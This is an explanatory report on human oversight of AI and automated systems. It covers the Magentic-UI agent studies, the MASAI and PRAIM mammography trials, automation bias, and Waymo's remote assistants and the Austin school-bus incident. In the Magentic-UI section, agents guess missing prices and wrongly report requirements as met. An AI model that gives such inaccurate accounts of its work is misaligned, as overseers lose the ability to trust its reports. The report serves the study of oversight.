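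Tasks on which the developers could use AI took 19 per cent longer. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and spent time reading and tidying up what it wrote. They also knew their projects so well that they needed relatively little time to do a task by hand (H), which makes the break-even success rate, R / H, high.

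In February 2026, METR reported on a larger follow-up with newer tools in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less. Both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought they probably understated the time saved, because AI had become so useful that some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half of their tasks without it, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to record how long each task took.

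The 19 per cent slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025 and is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more likely to last, because better models don't make people better at timing themselves. A company that estimates its savings by asking staff how much faster they feel could mistake a slowdown for a saving.

### Making an agent's work easier to check

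Companies can also save time by reducing R. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, gives an agent a web browser, a place to run code and access to files, and shows the user what it does with them. If someone asks it to buy museum tickets, the agent first proposes a plan, which the user can edit, for example to insist on the museums' own websites. The user can take over the browser if the agent gets stuck. The agent stops for approval before any action it cannot reverse, such as the payment, so the user is in the loop for that step and on the loop for the browsing.

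These controls all depend on the user noticing that something is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once with the ordinary display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Users noticed this in three of the six cases but still didn't get the right answer. Other users saw problems and accepted them. One received five of the six tuna recipes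 on a website and decided that five were enough, so what counts as an error depends partly on the user.

The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a short text linked each claim to its evidence, and a checklist set out what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. People recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the text and 65 per cent with the checklist. Each summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Users who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows only the agent's plan, and an agent can follow a sensible plan but still make mistakes such as copying the wrong price.

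For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full display and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when the user found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
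| Confidence when the user missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because people using the old one also rejected two right answers. With the new display, people who missed an error were more confident than people who found one, whose confidence averaged 4.2.

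With 12 participants, none of these differences is certain, and the time saving in particular could be due to chance. The misplaced confidence may have arisen because the researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly stated that it had met a requirement, the new display showed a green tick beside it. Such a display helps people navigate the agent's account, but they still have to check the original website to discover that the account is false. Many participants did so and effectively repeated the task, which may be why the two displays gave such similar results. Several said they would not take this much trouble in everyday life.

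### Whether a person and an AI system do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects, found that on average a person and an AI system together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Companies spend time on review because they expect the opposite, that the two will make fewer mistakes together than separately.

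Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, but clearly better than people without AI. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise the result as teams doing "worse on average than either alone", which wrongly implies that people did better without AI. Suppose a clerk judges 85 per cent of invoices correctly, an agent 95 per cent, and the clerk with the agent's advice 92 per cent. The advice has helped the clerk, but the company would have made fewer mistakes by using the agent alone.

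The result also depended on whether people or the AI system did better alone. Adding the system tended to help when people were better, but adding a person tended to make the outcome worse when the system was better. An error-prone reviewer lowered the accuracy of the river-temperature forecasts in much the same way. This is probably because people who are better at the task are also better at telling when to ignore the system. As models improve, reviewers will make the outcome worse on average in more and more tasks, unless they have information that the model lacks.

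Vaccaro and colleagues found losses mainly in tasks where people chose between given options, and better results where they created something, such as a text or an image. Far fewer experiments involved creative tasks, so that contrast is less certain. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before most people had used an agent. In most, a person saw the system's suggestion and then made the final decision on every case. Hardly any divided the work beforehand so that the person and the system each handled the parts they did best.

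## Breast cancer screening in Sweden: software decides how many radiologists look

A Swedish breast-screening trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), divided the work beforehand. Software scored each woman's mammogram, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two examined it. Radiologists working this way did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers than under the usual procedure.

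### Ordinary double reading

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to screening every 18 to 24 months. Before the trial, radiologists in the programme found cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, since one may notice what the other missed. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, it takes almost 2,300 second readings to find one more cancer. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

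In the Skåne region, where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's assessment. The radiologists can clear the woman, recall her for further tests, or refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together.

### How the score allocated the work

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One group had ordinary double reading. In the other, Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with each score meant to cover about a tenth of examinations.

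| Score | Radiologists who read it | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | None |
| 8 to 9 | One | Shown after a first look |
| 10 | Two | Shown after a first look |
| Highest 1 per cent | Two, with instructions to recall unless it is an obvious false alarm | Shown after a first look |

Transpara only scores and marks images, so it is not an agent. But the allocation rule built on its score works like the confidence thresholds discussed earlier, and at least one radiologist reads every woman's mammograms. For 368 women there was no score, mostly because the software had failed. Their mammograms got the usual double reading, so software failures led to more human review.

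The radiologists knew each image's score before they started reading it. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence them, expecting fewer false alarms on images known to be low-risk and fewer misses on those known to be high-risk. The marks stayed hidden until the end of the reading, which resembles the proposal by Mitchell and colleagues that people make their own decision before they see the agent's.

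The score separated the women very well. An interim analysis by Lång and colleagues covered the first 39,996 women in the software group:

| Score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

These figures leave out any cancer that the radiologists missed. This matters most for images with low scores, which only one radiologist read, expecting to find nothing. Judging whether the rule was safe required counting the cancers that appeared later.

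### Fewer readings, less time and less money

The 44 per cent can be reconstructed from the published figures, if each consensus meeting counts as two readings.

| Readings | With software | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| First readings | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Second readings | 4,168 | 52,872 |
| Readings at consensus meetings | 4,046 | 3,916 |
| Sum | 61,257 | 109,660 |
| Total reported | 61,248 | 109,692 |

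The 4,168 second readings covered 3,800 examinations with a score of 10 and the 368 without a score. Based on the reported totals, the radiologists did 48,444 (44.2 per cent) fewer readings. The reduction came entirely from second readings, and there were slightly more consensus meetings than before.

Nobody measured how much time this saved. Lång and colleagues assumed that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, which would put the saving for the full trial at about 970 hours. But some examinations take longer to read than others. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, timed radiologists in Germany who used a different program. The radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest.

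If the shorter time applies to scores of 1 to 9 and the longer one to scores of 10, reading 1,000 women's mammograms twice would take 22.8 hours. The Swedish rule would reduce this to 12.7 hours, a saving of 44 per cent. If each consensus meeting also takes two radiologists five minutes, both totals rise by just over six hours and the saving falls to 34 per cent. The five minutes is a guess, but any work that the software does not reduce will lower the percentage saved.

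The software could also slow down each reading, though probably not by much. Twelve radiologists in the experiment *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* took 30.8 seconds per examination with software and 29.4 without, according to *Sharper screening*, an article about the results. The difference could be due to chance.

Whether the clinic saves money depends on what it pays for the software. The rule saved about 0.92 readings per woman, which at 50 readings an hour is 66 seconds of a radiologist's time. If that time costs €100 an hour, the clinic saves about €1.80 per woman, and the saved reading time alone will not cover a licence that costs more than this. Earlier treatment may save far more, while extra tests and operations add costs. In 2025, Hernström and colleagues were still working on the economic analysis. A clinic that cannot fill its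 vacancies may also value the saved hours at more than the wages for them.

### More cancers found at screening

Radiologists found 338 cancers in the software group and 262 in the other group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the two rates was 1.29, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.51, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Radiologists recalled 83 more women in the software group, with only seven more false alarms.

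Finding more cancers can lead to overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that grow so slowly they would never have harmed the woman. Treating these cancers does harm for no gain. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues point out that the number of low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not rise. Among the invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in grade I, the least aggressive grade.

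The trial tested several changes at once. In the software group, fewer images got a second reading, and radiologists could see the software's scores and its marks on the images. Presumably the scores and marks more than made up for the missing second readings, but no group had single reading without software, or software without a radiologist. The result therefore does not contradict Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people and AI systems together often do worse than the better of the two alone.

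### Cancers that appeared after a clear result

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the other group.

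MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers try to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin they fix in advance. They usually do this when the new method has some other advantage, in this case the work it saved. Lång and colleagues had set the margin at 20 per cent more interval cancers. To pass, the entire confidence interval for the ratio of the software group's rate to the control group's had to lie below 1.20.

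The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed, though narrowly. To show that the method reduced interval cancers, the whole confidence interval had to be below 1.00. The data fit anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The ASCO Post's *Interval cancer rate with AI supported mammography screening* gives the same result as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

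Much of the publicity presented this as a proven reduction. The Lancet's press release, published by ecancer as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), said the method "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) put the 12 per cent in its headline. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* reported that AI had improved breast cancer patients' outcomes for the first time. The 12 per cent comes from 82 cases against 93, a difference of 11 among more than 100,000 women.

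*Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (Hall, 2026) lists as a takeaway that the software "reduced interval cancers", but also quotes Gommers and colleagues as writing that the study "was not powered to show superiority". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, correctly calls the difference in interval cancers nonsignificant.

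The press release also emphasises that the software group had 27 per cent fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes, 43 against 59. If real, this would be the most valuable benefit. But a rough calculation gives a confidence interval of about 0.49 to 1.08 for the ratio between the groups, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, like the clerk's catch rate. It was 80.5 per cent with software and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who get a clear result, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

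The software group's sensitivity of 80 per cent may be too high, because it counts cancers that might not otherwise have appeared within two years. Counting both screening and the two years afterwards, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the software group and 355 in the other. Radiologists found 76 more in the software group at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared later. The other 65 may be cancers found more than two years early, cancers that would never have caused trouble, or partly chance. If none of the 65 would have appeared within the two years, leaving them out would lower the sensitivity to 77 per cent. The next screening round should help distinguish these explanations, because cancers that radiologists found early will be missing from it.

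### A larger German study without random assignment

The reading times come from the PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues, which covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software was made by the Berlin company Vara, where some of the researchers work. It tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

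Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 per cent. These figures are adjusted for selection bias, which Eisemann and colleagues call "severe" and which arose because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. Some used the new program to read examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their old program for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom function.

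They corrected for it by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and radiologists recalled more women with the software than without. After it, radiologists recalled slightly fewer women with the software. The correction held up in several checks, but a result that depends so much on it is weaker evidence than one from a randomised trial.

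The safety net provides some independent support. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, and found 204 cancers as a result. That is 0.8 per 1,000 women in the software group, close to the adjusted difference of 1.0. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the alerts that radiologists rejected.

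In PRAIM's software group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Among the remaining examinations, they found one for about every six recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 57 per cent and recalls by 15 per cent, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without software, but the 20 women with cancer would have received a clear result. Most women's examinations would then be read only by software, and the people running the programme would have to decide whether avoiding about 1,900 recalls is worth missing 20 cancers.

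### When the software is wrong

Incorrect AI suggestions can badly mislead radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

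These numbers show that software can mislead even experts, but they don't measure how often it does so at work. No patient depended on the answers, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than a system in clinical use would be. Each suggestion was also just a conclusion, whereas Transpara marks an area that the radiologist can inspect.

A missing mark can do as much harm as a wrong one. In *Automation bias in action*, ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 examinations once with the software and once without it, six weeks apart. Their median sensitivity for the cancers that the software missed was 71 per cent without it and 39 per cent with it. The test contained 14 such cancers, many more than a reader would normally meet in 60 examinations. A woman with cancer and a Transpara score of 3 faces the same danger, because her only radiologist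 sees a low score and no marks.

MASAI's results are somewhat reassuring because they already include any such errors. If low scores had led radiologists to miss many more cancers, and nothing had made up for it, the software group would have had more interval cancers. Lång and colleagues take the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that the bias did no harm, but that rate could only show harm from wrong marks, not missing ones. The radiologists also often disagreed with the software. They recalled only 39 per cent of the 655 women in its highest-risk category, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms.

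Ordinary double reading can suffer from this bias too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. A second radiologist in Skåne, who sees the first one's assessment, may be influenced in the same way. Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. All of them had taken the course, so the trial could not show whether it helped.

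### Whether doctors lose skill

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can highlight them on the screen. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients with the software and 40.4 per cent without it.

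In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Sánchez treats this as an early signal, which seems right because the researchers did not assign anyone at random. The patients examined without AI may have been different once the software was available, and the season or the doctors' workload may have affected the results. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts. Even if the whole drop was real, the doctors might have been making less effort rather than losing skill.

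MASAI offers a little evidence on the same question, because the same 16 radiologists read both groups' mammograms, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. If the software had quickly weakened their unaided reading, they would have found fewer cancers than before the trial in the group without it. They found 5.0 per 1,000 women there, about the same as before. But they also read without software about half the time, which is the kind of regular practice that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, and radiologists who always have the software would not get it.

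### Who answers for a missed cancer

If a woman's mammogram gets a score of 9, one radiologist clears her, and a doctor finds a cancer 14 months later, it may be nobody's fault. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the three-dimensional screening mammograms of 46 women with interval cancers. They judged that 8 of the cancers had been missed and that 19 showed no sign on the images. The reviewers knew that each woman had cancer, which makes faint signs easier to see, so the share of real mistakes may be even lower.

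If a radiologist clears a woman whose cancer was visible on the mammogram, the radiologist is the obvious person to answer for it. Lång and colleagues present the radiologist's final say partly as a practical way to meet legal requirements, since the law on software that reads alone is still uncertain. But whoever runs the screening programme, not the radiologist, decides which scores get only one reader, and so accepts that a second person will not see some cancers. That decision needs its own justification, even when each radiologist has been careful.

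The screening programme and the software's maker are also the only ones who can notice if the scores become unreliable. Sánchez gives the example of software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Doctors had not recognised how poorly it performed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

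Malpractice law usually defines negligence as a departure from customary practice, but there is no settled custom yet for using AI. According to Sánchez, doctors may therefore be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information if they reject a correct one. In MASAI, radiologists did not recall about 400 women whom the software had placed in its highest-risk category. Most of those decisions were probably right, but if one of the women later developed cancer, her file would show that the software had flagged her.

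The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has already received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to an opinion article by Daniel Sokol that Sánchez cites. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason beyond the fact that the software made it. A signature alone would not show that reason, as the cases of insurance company doctors discussed later illustrate. Recording one is feasible for the 1 per cent of women in the highest-risk category. But at 50 examinations an hour, a radiologist has 72 seconds for each woman, which leaves little time to explain every agreement with a low score.

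## Waymo: remote staff who answer questions from driverless cars

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in American cities. Its software steers and brakes, and it also decides when to ask remote staff for help, which is the last of the four allocation rules in the first section. Unlike the Swedish radiologists, at least one of whom saw every woman's mammogram, the staff see nothing of a ride unless the car sends them a question. A few dozen people can therefore serve thousands of cars, but they cannot correct a mistake that the software has not detected.

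### From the question to the answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistance operators, or RAOs. Waymo's reply, published in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Company Responses to RAO Letter* (2026), explains how its cars ask for help. When a car's software cannot decide how to handle something, such as an obstacle in its lane, the car sends a question with views from its cameras, and may slow down or stop. An assistant from a shared pool who has passed the test for that type of request then gives information or suggests a path. The software compares this advice with what the sensors currently show, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

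The car keeps driving itself while it waits for an answer, and according to Waymo it resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies. For those requests, the assistant is at most on the loop. If a car has stopped and its software can't find a way to proceed, it stays stopped until someone answers, so the assistant is in the loop. The same person may switch between these roles many times in a shift.

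Waymo's assistants do not steer the cars. A specially trained team in the United States has a tool that can make a stopped car move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 the team had used it only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff take direct control of a car as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

Answering questions suits people better than the uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge described. But the assistants don't know what happened before the question arrived, and they have seconds to understand a street they may never have seen. Waymo measures their work by correctness and handling time, so an assistant who looks again at a confusing picture may score better on correctness but worse on time.

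### The delay between car and assistant

The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centres and 250 for those abroad, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half the assistants work in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on the companies' replies, calls the overseas centres an unnecessary risk. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

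That research has limited relevance to Waymo, because its remote staff don't have to brake or steer over the connection. Waymo says the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds", so an extra tenth of a second each way hardly changes it. The slowest answers would matter more, but Waymo gave only medians for the connection. A separate concern in the report is driving licences. The assistants in the Philippines hold local licences and learn American road rules in training, while the other companies generally require an American licence.

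### What 43 cars per person means

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per assistant. This ratio is a poor measure of how busy they are, because their workload also depends on how often each car sends a request and how long each request takes.

| Each car sends a request | Time per request | Work per hour from 43 cars |
|---|---|---|
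| Once an hour | 10 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Once an hour | 1 minute | 43 minutes |
| Every 10 minutes | 10 seconds | 43 minutes |
| Every 20 minutes | 1 minute | 129 minutes |

One person would be idle for most of the shift at the workload in the first row, but would receive more than two hours of work every hour at the workload in the last.

Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out for the number of robots one person can handle. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a 2023 paper on controlling swarms of robots, gives it as

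fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT,

where IT is the interaction time, which a person spends on one robot, and NT is the neglect time, for which the robot can then do without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. A car that needs one minute of help every hour has a neglect time of 59 minutes and a fan-out of 60. On that assumption, 43 cars per person is below the limit. If each car needed two minutes an hour, the fan-out would be 30, and 43 would be too many.

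In experiments, people have managed far fewer robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes a study by Olsen and Wood in which the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight. But the users in that study had to assign goals to simulated robots searching an area. Waymo's cars get their destinations from passengers and need help only when something unusual happens, so they should be able to go much longer without human attention.

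The formula also assumes that requests arrive one after another, with no gaps or overlaps. If each assistant had 43 dedicated cars, each sending a one-minute request once an hour, the assistant would already be busy for about seven requests in ten. Waymo's shared pool largely solves this problem. All 3,000 cars would keep 50 of the 70 assistants busy on average, and if the requests were independent, standard queueing formulas imply that only about one request in 200 would have to wait. The real pool is less flexible, because not every assistant is allowed to answer every type of question.

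A single event can also make many cars send requests at once. In December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars asked for confirmation at dark junctions. The backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) calculates how many remote operators a taxi fleet needs so that requests exceed the available staff only 0.1 per cent of the time. In its most extreme case, where requests arrive 500 at a time, a fleet of 1,000 cars still needs no more operators than cars. A company that staffed for such surges would have only a modest advantage over ordinary taxis and would pay most of its assistants to wait.

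A shortage of remote staff would be worse in a wider emergency. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a scenario in which 147,000 vehicles all need a remote driver at once and 19,072 such drivers are available in the whole United States. Waymo's cars can pull over without help, so a shortage of Waymo's assistants is more likely to block streets than to cause crashes.

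### The missing number

All seven companies, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that the number of requests was "not material" to judging its driving system, partly because the cars resolve most of them on their own. It also said that requests per mile had fallen considerably, but gave no rate for any year. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent by 2026. The mix of problems changed, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

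Waymo's other figures at least set an upper limit on how much human attention its cars receive. The cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. Seventy assistants can provide 4,200 minutes of work in that hour, so even if they never paused, each mile received at most about 11 seconds of attention on average. The published figures are therefore consistent with very different degrees of autonomy, from a ten-second request every mile to one every thousand miles with most of the assistants idle.

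The fleet has grown since then. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026. With 70 assistants, that would be 64 vehicles per person. If requests per mile have fallen by a third and each car drives as far as it used to, those 64 cars generate about as many requests as 43 did before. Outsiders cannot judge whether more vehicles per assistant means better software or busier staff without knowing the rate of requests.

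### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended two stop arms, the hinged signs that tell other drivers to stop, on the side nearest the oncoming lanes.

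An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver went past, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

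Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the robotaxi asked the question because other cars were passing the bus. The NTSB reports only the order of events, but the explanation is plausible, since traffic passing a school bus is some evidence that its signals are off.

In his report, Markey asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, but neither is likely to explain the wrong answer. The assistant worked at an American centre, and the signals were on before the question and still on after the answer, so a picture a few seconds old would have shown them. The assistant may have had a poor view, misread the question or answered too quickly. By September 2026 the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

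The incident was one of many. The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, and Waymo had recalled its software to correct them. It finished the update on 17 November 2025. Most of the incidents identified by NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, happened after that date, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

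An update that makes a car stop for buses does not prevent this kind of failure, because the car did stop. The update would also have to change how the car responds to a wrong answer from remote staff. The school district had proposed a simpler remedy, keeping Waymo's cars off the roads around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that they obeyed the law, but Waymo refused.

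### When a car can reject advice

All seven companies gave assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's report argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this, and it does, but more for answers to the car's questions than for suggested paths. The car can use its own sensors to check a suggested path for cyclists and other obstacles. But if it asks whether a bus has its signals on, that is because its software could not tell, so it has little evidence for rejecting a wrong answer. This is also when a wrong answer does the most harm. The way past the bus may also have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would not have stopped the car.

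Some invented numbers show what a more cautious rule would require. Suppose that the software puts the chance of active signals at 60 per cent, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance becomes

(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95) ≈ 0.07.

The signals are then probably off, so software that acts on the more likely answer will drive on. But a 7 per cent risk of illegally passing a bus that is loading children is far too high when the car could wait a minute or so instead. If Waymo accepted a risk of at most 1 per cent, a single "No" would be enough only if the software's initial estimate was 16 per cent or lower. Otherwise the car should stay where it is or ask someone else. A second "No" would reduce the risk to about 0.4 per cent if the two assistants' mistakes were unrelated, which is doubtful when both look at the same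 unclear picture.

Like the reviewer in the escalation experiment, a remote assistant can be wrong, and here a wrong "No" can kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" only delays a taxi. Waymo could therefore keep the car stopped if even one assistant answers "Yes" and release it only if more than one answers "No".

### The safety record and what it measures

Waymo told Markey's office that in its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. The company made this calculation itself, and the comparison depends on how well the human figures match the roads and conditions in which the cars drive. Still, moderate errors would not remove a tenfold difference. There is much less evidence on deaths. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die in crashes, so at the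 national rate there would be only one or two deaths in 127 million miles.

This figure leaves out other harms. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a CNN investigation found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Human drivers also break the law around school buses, and five of the six vehicles that passed the one in Austin had human drivers. Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than people are, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Testing that claim would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered and how many it passed.

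The crash record also provides almost no evidence about the remote staff, because it covers the cars and the staff together and Waymo has no comparable fleet without assistants. Waymo says their advice is not meant to prevent imminent collisions, which happen too fast. When a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the software braked. Waymo says it cut the speed from about 17 miles an hour to under 6, and the girl reported minor injuries. An assistant in Novi then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Mistakes by assistants are more likely to cause traffic violations and blocked roads than crashes, so a fleet with poor remote assistance could still have an excellent crash record.

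Assistants also cannot help a car that does not request it. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California, in November 2026. If a car's software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the car has no reason to request help, and Waymo's assistants do not watch cars that have not sent a request. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says that its remote staff monitor the fleet. They might spot such a car sooner, but they would face the vigilance problem that Waymo's arrangement avoids.

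### Who counts as the driver

Because a driverless car has no driver to fine, a 2017 Texas law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for traffic offences, whether or not the owner is in the car. Waymo therefore cannot use the remote assistant's "No" as a defence. The Austin school district issued $300 tickets for the violations, which are too small to matter to a company of Waymo's size. A 2025 Texas law also requires commercial driverless services to have a state authorisation, which the state can suspend.

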